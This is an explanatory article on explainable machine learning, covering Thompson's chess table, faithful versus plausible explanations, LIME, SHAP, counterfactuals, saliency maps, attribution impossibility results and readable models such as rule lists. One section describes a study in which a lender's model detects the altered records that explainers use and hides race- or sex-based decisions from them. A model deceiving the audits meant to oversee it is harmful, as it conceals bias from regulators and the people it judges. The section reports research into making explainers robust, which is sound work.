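# Explainable machine learning and whether explanations let humans and computers understand each other's decisions

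## What it means to explain a decision and to understand one

Explainable machine learning is the part of computer science that tries to give people reasons for a computer's decisions. Engineers fit the programs that make these decisions to past examples instead of writing out their rules. Such programs score loan applications, read X-rays or rank job candidates. Researchers also call the subject explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretability, often meaning the same thing. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Sokol and Flach trace it back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as written rules. It became a large field only around 2015, according to the *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

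People want these reasons for different purposes. A refused applicant may want to appeal, a doctor has to decide whether to act on a diagnosis, and an engineer is looking for faults. Researchers disagree about what would help them, partly because "explain" and "understand" each have several meanings. A chess program from 1977 helps to distinguish these meanings.

### Thompson's table

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. With correct play, the queen's side wins from all but a few starting positions, and masters ordinarily expect to win it against anyone. Thompson's program played the rook's side. He had no complete set of rules for playing the ending, so he had the machine work backwards through every possible position, about four million of them, and store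 the best move for each. To play, the program looked up the current position and made the stored move, which for the losing side was the one that delayed defeat the longest.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, describes what happened next in *Human Window on the World* (1984), a chapter of a book he wrote with Rory Johnston. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning. Chess players learn never to separate king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection, but the program did so repeatedly without losing. When Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind the defence, neither the program nor Thompson could tell them anything except "It's in the table."

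That answer was true. The program made each move because the table contained it, and anyone could have printed the table and checked. But the masters lacked an explanation in terms they could use, such as a threat, a goal or a plan for the next few moves. Michie called the missing part a "conceptual interface", a shared set of concepts that a person and a machine could use to exchange knowledge.

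In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino compare two programs that play the same chess ending. One looks up its moves in a table. A person could carry out this procedure by hand, as if using a telephone directory, and never learn why a move was good. The other is a very short program that holds only the rules of chess and searches ahead through every continuation. A person can read it and check that it is correct, but cannot follow the search in their head for more than a few moves. The full explanation of why it chose a move might be a tree of a hundred million positions, so printing out more of the computation would not help a person understand the choice. Michie called the range between these extremes, where a person can both understand the method and carry it out, the "human window".

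He used chess to stand for automated systems more generally. He imagined two supervisors watching an automated factory or defence system that suddenly does something as odd as separating king and rook. They have to decide whether it has broken down or worked out something they have missed, and the system cannot explain what it did. Van Emden and Vellino report a real case from the 1970s, when the Hoogovens steel company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the computer. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was running well. After they learned not to, they failed to intervene when it was necessary.

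Michie concluded that the decisions of a responsibly designed system must be "not only scrutable but refutable". He did not ask this of every program. He thought a scheduling program could be entirely opaque if it did what a manager wanted. He also allowed that an opaque table might prompt experts to work out theories of their own, and something like that happened in chess. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne failed to beat Thompson's table within the fifty moves the rules allow, studied the ending, and won a second game on the fiftieth move.

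### Models, features and a small loan

Thompson's table held the right move for every position. The programs that people now want explained generalise from examples, so their decisions are not guaranteed to be right.

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) gives the basic vocabulary. A feature is one piece of input information, such as income or age. A record is one case, such as one past borrower, with a value for each feature. The target is what the program should predict, here whether the borrower repaid. Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers. The computer runs the formula on past records, compares the results with what happened, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors, usually many thousands of times. The formula with its final numbers is the trained model, which takes in a new record and returns a prediction.

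Suppose a bank has a model with two features, yearly income and existing debt. The model returns an estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends when the estimate is 60% or more. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 asks for a loan. Here is what the model returns for her and for three other combinations:

| Income | Debt | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision |
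|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 90% | Lend |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | 80% | Lend |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | 75% | Lend |
| $30,000 | $20,000 (the applicant) | 45% | Refuse |

The effect of debt depends on income. The extra $10,000 of debt lowers the score by 10 points at the higher income and by 30 points at the lower one. So even in a model this small, there is no single obvious answer to how much the debt mattered.

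The applicant sees none of this. To her the model is a black box, because she knows the input and the output but cannot follow what happened in between. Sokol and Flach, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, give two reasons a model can be opaque. Its owner may keep the workings secret from outsiders, though its makers may understand them well. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. A large neural network, which is made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, can contain billions of trained numbers. An engineer can print every one of them and still not know why the model refused a loan.

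Disclosing a secret model does not make it easy to understand if it is complex. Sokol and Flach distinguish transparency from understanding, and they treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on both the reader and the model. They use the example of a decision tree, which works through a branching series of simple questions ("Is income above $40,000?"). Anyone can follow a tree with five questions. A tree with five thousand is just as open to inspection, because each question is still readable, but hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind.

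Understanding a model's decisions matters even when it predicts well, because a good score can hide a bad method. Molnar's *Introduction* describes several such cases. A model built to detect whales had learned to rely on quirks of the audio files, and another told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Neither flaw lowered the model's score on the test data, because the test data contained the same accidental patterns.

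### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because of your debts. Your income made no difference." Most people would believe this explanation, since debts are a familiar reason for refusing a loan. The table shows that it is false, because the model would have approved her with the same debts and an income of $50,000.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces a person. The bank's letter is plausible but unfaithful. "It's in the table" was faithful, but it satisfied nobody as an account of the defence. An explanation can easily have one property without the other, because checking faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model, while plausibility depends only on the reader's reaction. The applicant has only the letter, so she cannot tell whether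 it is faithful.

Rosenfeld and Richardson describe justifications, which are related to plausible explanations. A justification is an argument that a decision was correct, and it gives no information about how the system reached it. For example, a loan officer might tell an applicant that many people in her position have defaulted. That could be true and a good reason to refuse the loan, but she still wouldn't know what the model did with her record or what to change before she applies again.

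### Four tests of understanding

Explanations are supposed to produce understanding, but researchers have never agreed on what understanding is. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still finds no uniform definition. The *Interpretability* chapter of Molnar's textbook gives two definitions: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The first is circular because it uses the word "understand", but an experimenter can measure the second.

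Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of human abilities, so whether someone understands a system depends on what they can do. Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, also count a person's inner grasp of the system. They separate comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do or decide something. Each can range from shallow to deep. The distinction seems sound, but an experiment can only measure comprehension through something the person does.

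The simplest test of understanding is whether an observer can predict what the system will do. The observer reads the explanation of the applicant's refusal, sees a second applicant with the same income and half the debt, and predicts the model's decision. An explanation's simulatability is how well observers do on such new cases. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviews 32 studies that measured understanding in experiments with people, and describes several versions of this test. Some researchers ask for the model's output on a new case. Others alter a case and ask whether the output would change, have people edit the input until it does, or ask which feature counted most. A known weakness of the test is that people can predict a system without understanding it. Someone with a printout of Thompson's table, for example, could predict every move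 without knowing what the defence was about.

A person may also need to notice the system's mistakes. Suppose $10,000 of the applicant's recorded debt is a loan that she has already paid off. The model processes her record as it would any other, but the refusal is wrong. Someone who could predict the model perfectly would predict this refusal too, and might not notice the mistake. This ability can be tested by checking whether people follow the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. The Hoogovens operators first doubted the system's control when it was good, and later trusted it when it was bad.

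Another ability is deciding better with the system than without it. Experimenters compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and call the result synergy if the pair does better than either alone. Chen and colleagues point out that in a yes-or-no task this ability is logically the same as the previous one, because a loan officer who knows that "refuse" is a mistake also knows that the answer is "lend". The scores for the two abilities can still differ, because an officer who overturns every refusal will catch every wrongful one but will also lend to everyone who is going to default.

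A person who can predict a model's decisions does not necessarily understand the task or know when the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove, within their own formal framework, that an explanation derived from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model, but can improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors only if they bring some knowledge of the task. In the loan example, even a perfect description of the bank's formula would not include the fact that the debt was paid off, so the officer has to learn that from another source.

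Michie used "refutable" to refer to the ability to correct the system, which falls outside the three kinds of measure that Chen and colleagues found in the literature. Fixing the applicant's record settles her case. But suppose the officer also knows that some debts, such as study loans with repayments that stop when income falls, rarely lead to default. To pass this test, the officer has to locate the fault, and the system has to change so that it handles her case and others like it properly without getting worse elsewhere. The bank's model cannot do that as it stands, because it has a single number for debt and no input for the kind of debt.

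Which ability matters depends on who uses the explanation, so one that helps one person may be useless to another. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, loan officers mainly need to judge the loans well, while loan applicants may care more about how the model decides and where it errs, so that they can appeal. Developers look for errors to change the model, and auditors check whether its behaviour is lawful.

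### From machine to person, and from person to machine

The first three abilities need information to travel from the machine to the person. Correction also needs it to travel from the person to the machine, which has had much less attention. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) illustrates this with a scatter of points, some marked plus and some minus, that look almost random. A machine that has to predict the mark of a new point can do little better than guess. A geographer then supplies a map showing that the points are places and the plus signs are all port cities. A machine that can use the map becomes completely accurate, but one that cannot use it does no better than before, however good the geographer's reason was.

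The map was in a form a machine could process. The officer's remark about study loans is an ordinary sentence, and it is harder to say whether computers can understand reasons given that way.

### Where the main views part

Researchers in this field disagree about whether explanations accurately describe the model, whether they help the people who receive them, and whether the machine can take in people's reasons in return.

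The most widely used approach keeps the black-box model and uses a separate procedure to explain a decision after the model has made it. Such a post-hoc explanation may give each feature a number for its share in the decision (a feature attribution) or state what would have had to differ for the decision to change (a counterfactual explanation). Critics of this approach want engineers to build models that people can read, so that the model is its own explanation. Researchers who draw on psychology and philosophy start from how people explain things to each other, which is selectively and usually in conversation. Others want to teach people what the machine has learned, so that they can use the knowledge without the machine. With language models, which are trained on text and produce text, a user can ask for the reasons and get a self-explanation, the model's own account in words. Sceptics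 would rather rely on tests and checkable evidence, much as doctors prescribe some drugs because clinical trials support them, without knowing how they work. Srinivasan and colleagues argue for two-way intelligibility, in which person and machine can each use, test and answer the other's reasons.

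## Explaining a black box after it has decided

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the problem that the most accurate model for a large dataset is often too complicated for people to understand. A simple model is its own best explanation, but a complicated one needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Post-hoc methods build that second model, so a bank can keep whichever model predicts repayment most accurately.

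Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give practical reasons for explaining a model using only its inputs and outputs. A program that does this can explain any model, including kinds not yet invented, and engineers can use it to compare rival models on the same terms. Explaining one decision is also easier than describing the whole model. No short description of a large network is true for every input, but one may be true for cases close to a single applicant, a property they call local fidelity.

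The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?" is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. Explanations of single predictions showed, as the accuracy score could not, that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

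### LIME

Ribeiro and his co-authors called their method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To see how it works, suppose the applicant whom the bank refused tries a credit union. Its model uses the same two features and returns a chance of approval. The credit union lends when that chance is at least 50%, and hers is 30%.

The explaining program cannot look inside the model, but it can run the model on altered records. To "remove" her debt, it replaces it with the debts of past applicants, one after another, and averages the results. That gives four numbers:

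| What the program keeps from her record | Average chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Income only | 70% |
| Debt only | 20% |
| Income and debt | 30% |

She earns more than most of the credit union's applicants and also owes more, so her income raises the chance and her debt lowers it.

LIME has four steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
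2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The usual weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, normally a weighted sum with a limit on how many parts it may use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

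In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z′ lists which parts are present in the copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The four rows of the table can serve as the copies. Her own record gets a weight of 1, each record with one feature removed gets 1/2, and the record with both removed gets 1/10. The best-fitting sum starts at 56.7%, adds 12 points for income and subtracts 38 for debt, which gives 30.7%. It misses the true 30% because no plain sum can match all four rows, since her income adds 20 points by itself but only 10 when her debt is also in the record.

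Someone has to choose those weights, and the choice affects the explanation. If the record with both features removed gets zero weight, the coefficients become +10 and −40. LIME also draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty introduced by fitting the simple model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" is responding to the colour of the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain it. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, a weighted sum may not be able to represent it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing users that figure along with the explanation.

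### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee wanted a principled way to choose the weights, so they used the Shapley value, a rule that game theorists have used since 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. A feature's weight is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

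The applicant's income and debt can be considered in only two orders. If income comes first, it raises the chance from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points, and debt then lowers it by 40 points to 30%. If debt comes first, it lowers the chance by 30 points to 20%, and income then raises it by 10 points to 30%. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes +15 points and debt −35. Together they make −20 points, the drop from the average chance of 50% to her 30%.

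With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, and v(S) is the average output when the program keeps only the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

This rule is attractive because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). An absent feature gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall (consistency). LIME's +12 and −38 lack local accuracy because they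 lead to 30.7% instead of 30%.

They called their version SHAP. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate the result. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. It forces the sum to be exact for the full record and the empty one, and weights each remaining copy based only on how many features it keeps. On the credit union's table, it returns +15 and −35 again.

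### The choice of baseline

The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the gap, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Suppose the credit union compares the applicant only with people it approved, who mostly earn more than she does. The average with nothing known might be 80%, with 70% for her income alone, 40% for her debt alone and, as before, 30% for both. Her income's Shapley value is now −10 and her debt's is −40. Her income now counts against her, although it counted in her favour in the first comparison and neither she nor the model has changed.

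In the misleading letter from the previous section, the bank blamed the applicant's debts and denied that her income mattered. The bank's estimate is 75% for her and 45% for someone with the same $30,000 income and half her debt, so in that comparison the whole 30-point difference is due to debt. For someone who earns $50,000 and owes as much as she does, the estimate is 35 points lower than hers, entirely because of income. Each attribution is correct for its own comparison, but the bank misled her by not saying which comparison it was making.

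Removing a feature also requires choosing what to replace it with. The program can fill in debts from all past applicants or only from those with incomes similar to hers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods give the same result only when the features are independent of each other. Using all applicants can create unrealistic ones, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous mortgage. Using only similar applicants avoids this but is harder to estimate. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using similar applicants but usually approximate it using all of them. After comparing the main families of methods, Sarpong and Commey conclude that they all rely on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to publish alongside their attributions.

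### Counterfactual explanations

A loan applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to a decision than about what to do next. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that an explanation should help her understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and that she can do all of this without knowing how the model works. Their example is a refusal letter: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

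To find such a statement, a program searches for a new record x′ that is as close as possible to the real record x and gets the desired output y′. It minimises

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d they suggest adding up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This kind of distance favours changes to a few features over small changes to all of them, which makes the answer easier to state.

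Suppose the credit union would lend to the applicant if she owed $12,000 instead of $20,000, or if she earned $50,000 instead of $30,000. If debts typically vary by $4,000 and incomes by $5,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives a distance of 2 for the debt change and 4 for the income change. The letter would give the closer one: "You were refused because you owed $20,000. If you had owed $12,000, we would have lent."

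Anyone with access to the model can check that sentence by running the altered record, which is an advantage over an attribution. But the sentence is incomplete, because the one about income is equally correct and may suit her better. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals.

They also tried the search on a small network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. At first it returned impossible values, such as 0.3 for race where the data allowed only 0 or 1. Once they restricted race to those two values, the closest counterfactuals changed Black students' race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the outcome. For finding systematic bias,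 they trusted statistics on many decisions more than explanations of single ones.

### Saliency maps

An image has too many pixels for a list of numbers to be useful, so researchers display the attribution as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the result. The simplest version uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a class, such as "bird", would change if a pixel x changed slightly.

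The gradient can be close to zero when the network is already certain, even for pixels that made it certain. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often all black, and moving towards the real image in small steps, adding up the gradients on the way:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Like SHAP values, these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. Other methods are designed to produce cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses the network's last layer of image filters to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp outlines by discarding negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

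People used to judge these maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this is risky. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should then change completely. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. With Integrated Gradients, the map's positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, so a person could have mistaken the map for a valid one.

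In another test, a network was trained on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. The Guided Backpropagation maps again highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar images. The maps looked plausible because they traced the object in the photograph, which they would have done for almost any network.

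Defenders of these methods replied that the test's results depend partly on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, even a good method may highlight that object for every network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects and trained networks to respond to only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from its maps for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some purposes. Passing the revised test is also only limited evidence that a method works, because outside such artificial tasks nobody knows what the correct map is.

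### Models that deceive the explainer

A lender might also want its explanations to be wrong. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered records, which often look unlike any real person's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by training a detector to recognise such records and building a model around it. The model decided purely by race or sex when a record looked real, but switched to a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature when the record looked altered.

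They tested this on records of criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), crime figures for American communities and German credit applications. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. The attack was less effective against SHAP, where the irrelevant feature displaced race or sex from first place in 84% of the Florida cases, all of the community cases and 85% of the German ones. When the innocent rule combined two irrelevant features, the success rate fell to 67% for Florida and 71% for the communities.

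Fooling SHAP also made the model less consistently biased. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased model in every test case, but those built to fool SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases, because the detector sometimes mistook real records for altered ones. The attack fails if the detector cannot tell them apart, so an explanation method that altered records only in realistic ways would be much safer. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reported that counterfactual explanations are vulnerable too. Researchers were still working on the attack in 2025, when *SHLIME* (2025) tried to make LIME and SHAP resist it, using the same scenario of a biased lender whose regulators can only query its model.

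This experiment shows that an explanation that reveals no bias is poor evidence of fairness when it comes from a company with something to hide. It does not show that LIME and SHAP mislead people about models that nobody has rigged.

### Methods that disagree

A more common problem for honest users is that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen this happen. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

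The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the Florida defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, were essentially uncorrelated (0.001). When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers they either followed habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

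Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues' data partly support them. On the Florida records, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity to small changes, agreed strongly with each other. So did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, which both measure contributions. The conflicts among these four methods were between the two pairs. LIME's −38 and SHAP's −35 for the applicant's debt differ for a similar reason. But knowing this helps only users who understand what each tool measures, and the practitioners' replies suggest that few do.

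*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) applied LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and its refinement GradCAM++ to three networks that detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. The overlap between the areas that any two methods highlighted ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, where 1 means identical areas. For two areas of equal size, 0.52 means that about half of each lies inside the other. The methods partly agree, but a pathologist who switched from one to another would often see a noticeably different map.

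The methods also ranked differently on different tests. GradCAM++ came closest to the outlines that pathologists had drawn around the tumours. SHAP did best on faithfulness, which da Silva measured by blanking out the highest-ranked pixels step by step and recording how far the network's confidence fell. Overlap with the outlines measures only plausibility, because a network can reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. The faithfulness test is also imperfect, because partly blanked images are unlike anything in the training data. da Silva used one benchmark, scored overlap only on tumours that the networks had correctly found, and did not test whether the maps help pathologists. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that researchers rely widely on heatmaps of whole slides, even to discover new signs of disease, but have barely investigated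 whether these heatmaps are valid.

### An impossibility theorem

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are popular partly because the scores they give to features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this property, called completeness, makes the scores unreliable for a very common purpose.

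The difficulty appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone. The attribution for income must equal the applicant's score minus the average score, because no other feature can account for the difference. An applicant with an average score therefore gets an attribution of zero, whether another $1,000 of income would raise her score sharply, lower it sharply or leave it unchanged.

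The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature parts, each feature gets the number it would get from its own part alone. The theorem also assumes a family of models flexible enough to vary freely on inputs away from the applicant's, as ordinary neural networks can. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, the family then contains a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell whether more income would help or hurt the applicant. No rule for interpreting the numbers is guaranteed to do better than random guessing across all such models.

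Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results. They also tested whether attributions are more reliable on real networks than in the worst case. They trained networks on eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time to measure how the output changed, and compared those changes with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

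Supporters of SHAP can answer that a Shapley value isn't meant to predict the effect of a change. It divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, and Sarpong and Commey list confusing these two things as a major source of misinterpretation. The applicant's +15 means that her income accounts for 15 points relative to other applicants, not that earning more would or wouldn't help her. This answer defends the mathematics but concedes that the values don't do what many people use them for. For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler method of deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly on records that differ in that respect.

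### Whether newer work has repaired the faults

The most general recent result suggests that users need to know something about the model itself, and that a better explanation method will not be enough. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The prediction already rules out every model that would have given a different one. The explanation is informative if it also narrows down how the remaining models could behave on other cases. In the version revised in November 2026, they prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any size. The same explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple, for example that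 the tree is shallow or that the output cannot change quickly.

The applicant's counterfactual shows why. She learns that the credit union would lend if she owed $12,000. If she knows nothing else about the model, it might still refuse her at $11,000. But if the credit union adds that her chance at $12,000 would be 55%, and that this chance never changes by more than four percentage points per $1,000 of debt, she knows that her chance at $11,000 is at least 51% and that she would get the loan. Günther and colleagues conclude that lenders should supply such facts about the model's stability with the explanation.

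Real models are neither completely arbitrary nor very simple, so the methods also need testing in ordinary use. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on sets of models that predict about equally well. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on a rank-based measure of faithfulness where random attributions score about zero. On wine quality, a harder problem with 11 correlated chemical features, the scores dropped to 0.29 and 0.31, which is still better than random.

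A test on language models gave weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP values for 116 features that researchers had extracted from inside a language model, then changed each feature directly and measured the effect. The size of the SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28, but their signs did not predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the linear version of the test, the plain weights of the fitted model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the finding by Bilodeau's group that simpler measures can beat complete ones at predicting the effect of a change.

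Other researchers have tried changing the model instead of the explainer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training, so that engineers can set how much disagreement they will accept. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since two methods can share a mistake. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the altered inputs that made it possible to deceive LIME and SHAP. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the attribution predicts what happens when someone alters the input, and only for kinds of alteration included in the model's training. A model trained to handle missing words gives meaningful answers when a program removes words. But developers have to plan for this before training, whereas the original appeal of post-hoc explanation was that it would work on any model without changing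 it.

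## Building models that people can read

Every method in the previous section leaves the black box in place. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks this is a mistake when the decision concerns someone's parole, medical treatment or loan. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that if an explanation matched a bank's black box on every input, the bank could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation will sometimes mislead. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot know whether theirs is wrong. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start.

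Even matching outputs would not be enough, because two models can produce the same outputs using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that the formula gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. It seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear formula that fits their effects poorly can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

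The dilemma has less force against explanations that don't copy the model. The credit union's statement that it would have lent to the applicant if she had owed $12,000 is exactly true, but it couldn't replace the model. Rudin answers that such statements don't help people combine the model's output with their own knowledge. For example, COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves. If the model is a black box, they can't tell how much to adjust the score, and may not even know that anything is missing.

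### Rule lists and point scores

A readable model is still a trained model, but the program searches only among models of a form that people can follow. A program called CORELS produced this list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
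3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet on the Broward County data its rates of false alarms and missed cases were similar to those of this list. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older programs add one condition at a time and can end up with 200 when five would be enough. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems that eliminate large groups of lists at once. In under a minute, it found the best list for Broward County and proved that no other list was better.

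A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers, so people can check the sum on paper. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. RiskSLIM, another program that Rudin describes, chooses the points from data, allowing only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalising each item it includes. One of its models uses five items to predict arrest within three years of release. People get a point if they are 18 to 24 and a point if they have at least two previous arrests, and lose a point if they are 40 or over. The other two items also concern previous arrests. For a total of s points, the predicted chance of arrest is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)). A 22-year-old with two previous arrests and no other points scores 2, which gives a 73% chance, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which gives 27%.

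### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

β₀ is a starting value and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model turns the score into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Separate curves cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature, as the effect of debt depended on income in the bank's model. Newer versions therefore add terms for selected pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which a person can read as a coloured map. The best-known version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees.

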